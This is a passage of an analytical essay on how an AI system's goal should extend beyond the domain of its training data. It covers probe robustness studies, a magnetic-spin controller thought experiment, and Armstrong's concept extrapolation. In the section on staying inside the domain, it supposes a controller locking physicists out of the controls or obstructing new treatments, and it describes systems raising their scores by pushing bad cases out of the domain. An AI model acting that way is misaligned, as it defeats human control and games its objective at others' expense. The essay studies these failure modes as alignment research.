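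*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result and adds positive ones. Detection may not be learnable even if familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap and the algorithm may take as many samples as each case needs. For instance, an unfamiliar reading could lie between familiar readings of 300.1 and 300.2 kelvin. But detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar data always lie more than some fixed distance τ from familiar data. The algorithm then accepts an input only if it lies within τ of one it has seen. Detection is also learnable if the two kinds of data don't overlap and the probabilities of one kind vary smoothly enough.

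These theorems concern the worst case, and detectors often work reasonably well in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and the usual benchmarks may have helpful properties such as a wide gap. But the designer has to know that the gap exists, and can't learn this from the familiar data. A value for τ is an assumption from outside the data, like the assumption in the gravity estimates that a coefficient was close to 1.

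### Probes for correct answers

Recent experiments measure how well a learned concept holds when conditions change. Many use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. In effect, the probe learns a concept of correctness from the answers in its training data.

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training data. They scored each probe by rejecting the answers it rated least reliable and measuring the quality of the rest. A score of 1 means the probe rejects answers as well as someone who knows their quality, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The table shows how one of the better probes did on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

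| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same data set as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other data sets, from the same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other data set, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several data sets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One data set, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe: the model's own probability for its answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

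For short answers, the probe was better than the model's own probability only on familiar data. It did little better than chance for long answers on all unfamiliar data. The decline is smaller when another language model judges answer quality, so part of it depends on the measure of quality. With that judge, the short-answer score fell from 0.68 to 0.45 under the greatest shift.

Results on familiar data were a poor guide to results on unfamiliar data. A similar probe, attached to the model's last layer instead of a middle one, scored 0.54 for short answers from its own data set. After training on one other data set for the same task, it scored −0.12, worse than chance. Combining probes may not fix this, since Stacey and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles of simple probes did not always generalise well.

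The same study found that simple probes still did well when trained and tested on the same data set, so the model's internal activity still carried information about correctness. But the relationship between that activity and correctness differed between data sets, which is why probes trained on one failed on another.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, examined which kinds of change make linear probes less reliable. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and paired each with a right and a wrong answer. A language model rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical notes and internet slang. They trained probes on four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using the textbook versions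 of 400 questions.

Each probe is measured by the chance that it scores a random correct statement above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. On new textbook questions the probes averaged 0.775. Changing the writing style lowered this by about 0.10, and a separate test with new medical specialties showed a drop of only 0.03. Moving to other exam collections caused larger drops, of 0.12 for medical questions from MMLU, a general benchmark, and 0.21 for MedMCQA, which contains questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

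The probes' confidence was unreliable even on their own data set. Across the four styles, the average gap between a probe's predicted probability and the observed frequency was 0.34. Fitting a correction curve reduced the gap to about 0.14, but it remained above 0.05, a common limit for good calibration, in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style. A system that abstained below 90% confidence could therefore still act on many answers that were much less than 90% likely to be correct.

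*Legible Failures* (2026) tests whether language models keep track of which details in a text belong together. Its probe stayed fixed while the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. In each case, it detected errors better than the model's own confidence did for all six models, with an average advantage of 0.100. When two of these changes were combined, it still did better for five of the six. The task stayed the same, which may explain why this probe did better than those of Stacey and colleagues did on new data sets.

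The models in the two studies with larger declines had at most 9 billion parameters and are much weaker than today's leading systems. Mishra and colleagues note that the results could differ at a larger scale.

### Unfamiliar inputs and failing concepts

A concept can still apply to an input that is unlike anything in the training data. Mishra and colleagues also tested their probes on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online. These questions were further from the training data than either of the other exam collections by every surface measure they used, but the probes scored 0.695 and 0.680 on the two larger models, well above the 0.52 to 0.60 range for MedMCQA. On the two smaller models, they scored only 0.606 and 0.542. The probes did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones for every model and writing style. Similarly, the concept of temperature still applies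 to a gas at a temperature the controller has never recorded, if the gas is in equilibrium.

A concept can also fail on inputs that look familiar. MedMCQA resembled the training data more closely than the public's questions did, but the probes did poorly on it. Mishra and colleagues then rewrote 100 of its questions in the format of the training set without changing the answers. The score barely changed, from 0.561 to 0.559. By elimination, they suspect the cause is how the exam's questions, and especially its wrong answers, were written.

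The gas controller may even receive an input identical to ones in its records. Suppose it has only the thermometer for matter, which reads 300 kelvin while the radiation is at 900 kelvin. The records contain thousands of readings of 300 kelvin, so a detector that receives only this reading cannot identify the problem.

A detector that measures distance from the training data would therefore have flagged the public's questions more readily than MedMCQA's, even though the larger models' probes were more reliable on the public's questions. If a system used such a detector to decide when to stop pursuing a goal, it could stop where the goal was clear and continue where the goal had lost its meaning. Disagreement within an ensemble is a more direct sign that a concept is failing, but only if the networks have learned different things.

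Someone has to check a concept under new conditions to find out whether it holds there. A second thermometer that responds to radiation would expose the controller's problem. Examiners can supply new labels for correct exam answers, and the results of Stacey and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on those labels would work again. But labels can't provide this check for a concept that has become ambiguous. If the people labelling a hospital's records have to decide whether sedated patients count as asleep, a system can learn to match their decision perfectly without anyone discovering what the original goal meant.

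## How should a system act once it is outside the domain of its goal?

Designers can leave a state without a utility, but a system that reaches that state still has to do something. Researchers have proposed some rules for what it should do, and other rules describe what a system does if nobody has thought about the problem. The controller that has to keep magnetic spins cold is a useful test of these rules, because physicists know what happens both inside and outside the domain of its goal.

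Suppose the controller controls 100 spins, and its goal is to minimise their temperature T. In all its data, fewer than half the spins were excited, and a lower T meant colder spins. When more than half are excited, T is negative and the spins are hotter than any body with a positive T. The apparatus can keep any number of spins excited from 1 to 99, and the controller can add energy, remove energy or reverse the magnetic field. In the first test, it starts with 25 excited spins. In the second, it has cooled the spins until only 1 is excited, and then a fault reverses the field and leaves 99 excited. The designers want it to end both tests with 1 excited spin.

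| Rule | Starting with 25 excited | After the fault, with 99 excited |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep applying the formula | Excites 51 | Goes to 51 |
| 2. Give no value to states outside the domain | Leaves the domain | Stays outside |
| 3. Never leave the domain | Cools to 1 | Has no instruction |
| 4. Keep several extensions of the goal and act only where they agree | Cools to 1 | Stops at 51 |
| 5. Extend the goal by its purpose | Cools to 1, if the purpose is to absorb heat | Cools to 1, if the purpose is to absorb heat |
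| 6. Ask people | Depends on how it describes the options | Depends on the description, and the spins give off heat while it waits |

### Keeping the formula or ignoring the outside

Rule 1 gives every state the value the formula assigns it, whether or not the state is inside the domain. So the controller excites 51 spins to reach −25 e/k, though under the same rule a goal of maximising 1/T would have led it to cool them. An advantage of the rule is that formulas often hold beyond the data. But a system following it has no reason to look for places where the formula stops matching what its designers wanted.

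Rule 2 assigns a value of zero to every state outside the domain. Whether the controller does better by leaving depends on how the scores inside the domain compare with zero. If the score is −T, every state inside scores between −25 and −0.22, so the controller does better by leaving. If the score is 1/T, the states inside score between 0.04 and 4.60, so the controller stays. Adding the same number to every score inside the domain can therefore change whether the system leaves, although it normally makes no difference to a goal.

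A system under rule 2 can also raise its score by pushing bad cases out of the domain. If the score is −T, a block with 49 excited spins scores −25. Exciting two more spins pushes the block out of the domain and raises its score to zero.

Using 1/T doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the controller manages two blocks of 100 spins and adds up their scores. Block A has 25 excited spins, and block B has 55, which already puts it outside the domain. The controller can pump energy from A into B until A has 1 excited spin and B has 79. The total score rises from 1.10 to 4.60, and the extra heat in B doesn't lower it. A hospital system that valued only patients like those in its records could similarly take beds and nurses away from everyone else without lowering its score.

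### Staying inside

Under rule 3, the system chooses the best plan among those that keep it inside the domain. From 25 excited spins, the controller cools to 1, as the designers wanted. The result is the same whether they wrote T or 1/T, because the two agree inside the domain.

A strict ban on leaving the domain is usually impossible to obey. If the surroundings keep 40 of the spins excited on average, the number will reach 50 or more by chance about 3% of the time. So the designers have to choose an acceptable probability of leaving. They also need a way to detect the boundary, and existing detectors are unreliable.

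The rule doesn't cover what the system should do once a fault has put it outside the domain. The designers could tell it to return by the quickest route, which works for the spins because the controller can reverse the field again. But often the system can't return. If a new disease spreads, for example, a medical system can't return to a world in which its records cover every patient.

The ban on leaving the domain could also give the system a reason to prevent change. Physicists sometimes reverse a field to study negative temperatures. If the ban covers every departure from the domain, whoever causes it, the controller does better if it locks the physicists out of the controls. A medical system might likewise do better by obstructing new treatments. If the ban covers only the system's own actions, the system won't interfere, but someone has to define which effects count as its own. For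 example, the physicists may be waiting for the spins to get cold before they reverse the field, so the controller's cooling helps cause the departure.

### Acting where several goals agree

Under rule 4, the system keeps a set of candidate extensions that all fit the original goal inside the domain. It ranks one outcome above another only if no candidate ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. This leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.

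The candidates "minimise T" and "maximise 1/T" both rank 1 excited spin above 25, and 75 above 99. They disagree whenever one state has fewer than half its spins excited and the other has more. The controller can therefore rank two states only when both are in the same half.

An incomplete ranking needs a default, such as staying put unless every candidate ranks the new state higher. With that default, the controller cools the system from 25 excited spins to 1. If it starts at 99, it stops at 51, because "minimise T" ranks every state in the lower half as worse than the present one. The final state therefore depends on the starting state, and a system that starts at 99 stays hot.

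Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that utility functions run into difficulty when a system has several independent objectives that can't be reduced to each other, which is a more general reason to doubt that a single function can express a goal. An incomplete ranking at least doesn't require an invented exchange rate between those objectives. For the spins, however, the designers did have a definite preference, and the ranking is incomplete only because the controller doesn't know it.

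A system can get a complete ranking by judging each outcome by its lowest score under any candidate. This requires a common scale, since T and 1/T have different units. The table below rescales both so that the worst state scores 0 and the best scores 1. It omits the state with exactly 50 excited spins, where T is infinite.

| Excited spins | Score for low T | Score for high 1/T | Lower of the two |
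|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.496 | 1 | 0.496 |
| 25 | 0.482 | 0.620 | 0.482 |
| 49 | 0 | 0.504 | 0 |
| 51 | 1 | 0.496 | 0.496 |
| 75 | 0.518 | 0.380 | 0.380 |
| 99 | 0.504 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case rule avoids the hottest state, but it rates 1 and 51 excited spins equally. Changing the scales could break the tie in either direction, and the controller has no data to determine which scales are right.

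Both versions also depend on the list of candidates, because agreement among them gives no protection if the right one is missing. Suppose the controller considers "minimise T" and "keep T as close to zero as possible", which both fit all its data. The second ranks 1 excited spin (T = 0.22 e/k) and 99 excited spins (T = −0.22 e/k) equally, while the first ranks 99 higher. Neither ranks 99 lower, so the controller ranks the hottest state above the coldest.

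### The purpose behind a goal

Rule 5 is to ask what the goal was for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, calls a version of it "rescuing the utility function". *Rescuing the utility function*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes people who value warmth in the world for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The article recommends that they go on valuing warm water, which is as warm as it ever was, rather than despair because fundamental physics contains no heat. By default, if X turns out to consist of Y, Y takes over X's role in the utility function.

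Some cases are harder. People might have valued "heat" in both fireplaces and chili peppers, and would then have to decide whether both still count. Others might have believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and concluded that they valued caloric. After learning that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the closest thing to it, perhaps electricity, or stop caring about warmth. Arbital suggests they could also go back to the feeling about warmth they had before the mistaken theory and work out what it applies to.

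The spin controller's designers made a mistake of this kind when they assumed that a lower T always means colder. To correct it, the controller needs information about why they wanted cold spins. Suppose they wanted the spins to absorb heat from a crystal. Spins at −25 e/k would warm the crystal, so the controller should cool them to 1 excited spin. But suppose they wanted the spins to be ordered, with as few arrangements as possible. There are 100 ways to excite 1 spin out of 100 and also 100 ways to excite 99, so the controller would have nothing to correct after the fault. Both purposes fit every instruction the designers gave and every state in the data.

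People with mistaken theories about warmth can still consult their feelings. An artificial system may have nothing comparable, so it would have to rely on evidence about its designers' purposes. Applying this to machines is an inference, since the article mainly discusses human values.

How far back to go is also disputed. Many explicit moral theories are incoherent or evil, which is a reason to discard them and start again from basic feelings. But the principle that all sapient beings should have rights is also an explicit theory, and people may have arrived at it partly through factual mistakes. Arbital doesn't settle the question. It considers letting one person look at the results and reject any that are horrifying, but notes the objection that ancient Greeks might have rejected our future because we think so little of a glorious death in battle.

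The article concedes that its approach rests on a value judgement. Someone who has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as someone who values the motion of particles. It argues only that people who haven't yet decided will find it unreasonable to end up valuing nothing. That seems a fair argument to make to people, but a system under rule 2 already gives no value to anything outside its goal's domain, and consistency gives it no reason to change.

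### Asking people

Under rule 6, a system outside its domain describes the options to people, waits for an answer and acts on it. Suppose two extensions of a goal are equally likely to be right, and acting on the right one earns 10 points while acting on the wrong one earns none. Guessing earns 5 points on average. If people answer correctly 90% of the time, asking earns an average of 9, so it is better than guessing unless the delay loses more than 4 points. If people are right only half the time, asking earns no more than guessing.

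The benefit also disappears if the system is already confident. Suppose it gives one extension a probability of 99%. If people who are right 90% of the time choose the other one, the probability falls only to about 92%. The system would do the same thing whatever they answered, so it has no reason to ask. Not asking is sensible if the confidence is justified. But a system that never considered the right extension can become confident in a wrong one and stop asking when it most needs help.

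People may also share the mistake in the goal. If the controller's designers have to choose between temperatures of 0.22 and −25, they will probably choose −25. If they have to choose which state to put next to the crystal, and the controller reports that one of them would warm it, they will choose correctly. The question has to use concepts that still work outside the domain, such as the direction in which heat flows. Choosing those concepts requires information about which consequences matter to people, which is part of what the question is meant to provide.

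Sometimes nobody has an answer yet. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, point out that a significant part of parliaments' legal work consists of clarifying concepts when new situations arise. People can therefore extend their concepts when asked, but doing so is a decision, and the answer may depend on who takes part and how the system words the question. Deciding also takes time, and while the controller waits for its designers, the 99 excited spins give off heat to everything they touch. The controller therefore needs a provisional rule, such as restoring the field if it can later undo that step.

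### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong and his colleagues have developed an approach called concept extrapolation, which combines asking people with keeping several extensions of a concept. Concept extrapolation means taking a concept defined in a narrow context and extending it safely to a more general one. They call it value extrapolation when the concept is part of a goal.

Franklin and colleagues use death as an example. Doctors once defined it as the stopping of the heart, which went together with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Surgeons can now stop a heart and start it again, so a police system that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. People adapted, and now generally define death in terms of the brain. Franklin and colleagues expect the definition to shift again if doctors learn to repair brains.

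They say the problem arises because most human concepts refer to collections of features that usually occur together. They exempt concepts that can be formalised mathematically, but this exemption seems too broad, since the spins could have a low T without being cold even though T had an exact formula.

The approach has two stages. First, the system generates several goals that fit its original data. Then it asks a person to choose, or pursues a cautious mixture of the candidates. A simple sum is a poor mixture, because a huge score on one candidate can make up for almost nothing on another. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the scores instead. For two candidates R₁ and R₂, the system maximises

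log R₁ + log R₂.

In the earlier example, a system has to get hospital patients to sleep. R₁ counts patients who lie still with their eyes closed, and R₂ counts those whose brains go through the stages of sleep. There are 20 patients and three possible actions. The numbers are invented.

| Action | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ + R₂ | log R₁ + log R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 6 | 12 | 3.58 |
| Dim the lights | 9 | 9 | 18 | 4.39 |
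| Sedate everyone | 20 | 1 | 21 | 3.00 |

Sedation ranks first when the scores are added, but dimming the lights ranks first when their logarithms are added. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time a score doubles, so the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 10 to 20. The mixture therefore gives more weight to a one-point change when a candidate's score is low. Multiplying every R₂ by 1,000 adds the same amount to every row, so the choice of units doesn't affect the ranking.

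The zero point does matter. If every score were 25 points higher, sedation would be the best action, since 45 × 26 is slightly more than 34 × 34. A designer has to know what counts as "nothing" on each scale, and outside the domain this may be as unclear as the goal itself.

Caution leaves less for the right goal as the number of candidates grows. If a system has 100 units of a resource and each candidate goal needs its own share, it maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the shares by making them equal. The right goal then gets 50 units when there are two candidates and 10 when there are ten. Armstrong accepts such losses in his example of a system trained on videos of happy people, which might otherwise fill the universe with videos. Pursuing a mixture of the candidate goals would use a lot of resources on videos, but it would also produce happy people.

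No mixture of candidate goals works well if the candidates are opposites. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked about someone who has always wanted a high bank balance. The same evidence also fits the goal of having a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore sudden reversals unless something in the person's behaviour hints at them. He also called the cautious mixture "more a placeholder than a full method".

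His reply deals with Filan's example but not with the spins. The designers' own goal, "minimise T", reverses past the halfway point, where hotter spins score better than cold ones. It is also the simplest statement of the goal, so a system that distrusts complicated exceptions wouldn't reject it.

### Experiments

The approach depends on the right goal being among the candidates. A picture of a handwritten zero above another zero seems to have two features, but Armstrong notes in the AXRP interview that each stroke of each digit could also be a feature. If the system also gets unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it can learn that the digits, rather than the strokes, are the features that vary separately. So new data help it find relevant candidates, even without labels.

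Aligned AI, a company Armstrong co-founded, turned this idea into a test with photographs. Smiling faces had the word "happy" written on them and other faces had "sad", and a program had to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words. It also received unlabelled photographs, some of which had the wrong word. The company reports that its method classified 92.5% of new images correctly when a tenth of the unlabelled ones were mismatched, while mostly random behaviour can score 75%.

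In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) then turned to the game in which agents learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. Their own agent, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), also explored 50 unrewarded levels with the coin elsewhere. It produced two candidate goals, corresponding to going right and getting the coin.

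One version of ACE maximised the plain average of the two candidates' scores. For another, a person could pick the right candidate by looking at two images, one scoring high under each. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels with the coin in random places.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over moving right at random |
|---|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% | |
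| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, average of both goals | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

There were too many test levels for these differences to be due to chance in which levels were chosen. The agents' behaviour also supports the numbers. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while ACE went back for the coin.

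Even so, the best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no figure for an agent rewarded for coins in random places, so we can't tell how many of these misses came from a wrong goal and how many from a lack of skill. ACE also had 100,000 extra steps of practice on the new kind of level after the human choice, while the standard agent had none. The paper also doesn't report how much the results vary between training runs.

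The experiment was also easier than most real cases because it had two plausible goals that a person could tell apart from a pair of pictures. There might be no pictures that show the difference between two candidate meanings of "healthy" inside a large world model. The agent also had to enter new conditions to learn that its goal was ambiguous. That was harmless in a video game, but a medical system can't safely collect its first 50 unfamiliar cases by trial and error. Armstrong told Fortune (2023) that he had seen good progress with half as many examples, and that the company hoped to need none.

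ACE is proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to check, and there seems to be no independent replication. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), by researchers outside the group, tests a similar idea on classifiers. Its method trains a network to give several answers that all fit the labelled data but differ on unlabelled data, then uses a little more information to choose between them. The tests used images and text in which a misleading feature always accompanied the right label, and the variety of answers was critical for learning quickly from a few extra examples.

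Success on one such test may not carry over to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared results on several tests of how well methods avoid relying on misleading features. Methods that did better on the Waterbirds test tended to do worse on NICO++.

### Deep values and surface features

The more recent *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests which extension language models choose when they have to choose one. Each model saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, who might, for example, always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that values justice and writes informally. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that values justice.

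Across nine models, the predictions followed the deeper value only 30% of the time. Every model was below 50%, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Explicit instructions to follow the deeper value raised the rate somewhat, but it stayed below 50%.

This study shows that the models tended to extend a preference based on its surface features, although people asked to rate the features could usually tell which were deep values. For example, someone who picks doctors for their careful explanations, and happens to have picked only family doctors, might get recommendations for more family doctors. The study didn't test ACE or any other method for generating candidates.

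The models' answers weren't strictly wrong, because the user's earlier choices fitted both explanations. Ashkinaze and colleagues also required each model to reply with only one of the two options, so a model that recognised the ambiguity could not ask the user about it. The study therefore measures the models' default guess, not how often they would ask if they could.

Armstrong still treats the problem as open. He now uses the term "value generalisation" for extending values to situations that nobody has met before. His August plan, *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026), lists solutions to the three components of value generalisation among the results he hopes to produce.

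### Accurate descriptions and what people value

All six rules assume that the limits of a concept are also the limits of the goal. But physicists set the limits of a theory by its prediction errors, and nothing in physics limits errors of value. This is the most serious objection to borrowing the idea of a domain for goals.

A tiny prediction error can cause a large loss of value. If value changes by at most L points per unit of some quantity, an error of δ in that quantity can lower the value by at most L × δ points. Physicists can estimate δ, but L depends on what people care about. Suppose a theory gives the temperature of a vessel to within 0.01 kelvin. If each kelvin is worth 1 point, the error lowers the value by at most 0.01 points. But if a cell culture in the vessel dies at 315 kelvin, and the value falls steadily by 1,000 points between 314.99 and 315.01 kelvin, L is 50,000 and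 the same error could lower the value by 500 points.

This calculation still assumes that people care about the quantity, but a concept may describe the world accurately even where people no longer care about what it describes. "The heart has stopped" is accurate in an operating theatre, but there it no longer means that the patient cannot be saved. "The temperature is −25" is also accurate for the spins.

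A concept may also stop working in situations people still care about. If doctors could rebuild a damaged brain, "brain death" would no longer separate the living from the dead, but families would still care whether the patient was coming back. A concept can also be replaced by two others, only one of which people value. Armstrong gives the example of temperature, since the physicist's quantity and the feeling of warmth both come from the everyday idea of heat. A heating system might keep a draughty room at the right temperature while everyone in it feels cold.

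Armstrong observes in the AXRP interview that the deeper theories of physics turned out to be simple, and that the older concepts approximate them. A concept is easy to extend beyond its domain when a better theory already contains a replacement for it. Human values may have no such theory, because Armstrong doesn't think they are pieces of one well-defined utility function.

Armstrong thinks people have extended values successfully. The American Declaration of Independence states that all men are created equal, and he sees votes for women as a fairly direct extension of that idea. Few people today would disagree that this was an improvement, but they judge it by values that already include the extension. Einstein's theory of gravity could have failed a test that Newton's supporters accepted as fair, but there is no such test for an extension of a value. Armstrong acknowledges that we rely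 on our values to judge whether a concept has been extended well.

The best reply is that people want most of the things they ask machines for as a means to something else. Whether the means will still lead to that end is a prediction, and experiments can find the domain in which it holds. The designers wanted a low T because spins with a low T absorb heat from a crystal. This holds with 49 excited spins and fails with 51, as anyone could discover by putting the spins next to a crystal and measuring which way the heat flows. Similarly, doctors could observe that some patients woke up after their hearts had stopped. In such cases, the goal has the same limits as an ordinary regularity, which the methods of physics can study.

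The reply doesn't cover things that people value for their own sake. Someone who values warmth itself can't learn from an experiment whether to go on valuing it as the motion of particles. The reply also works only if the system knows what its goal is meant to achieve. A controller will know to check whether a low T still keeps the crystal cold only if it has been told that this is the reason for minimising T.
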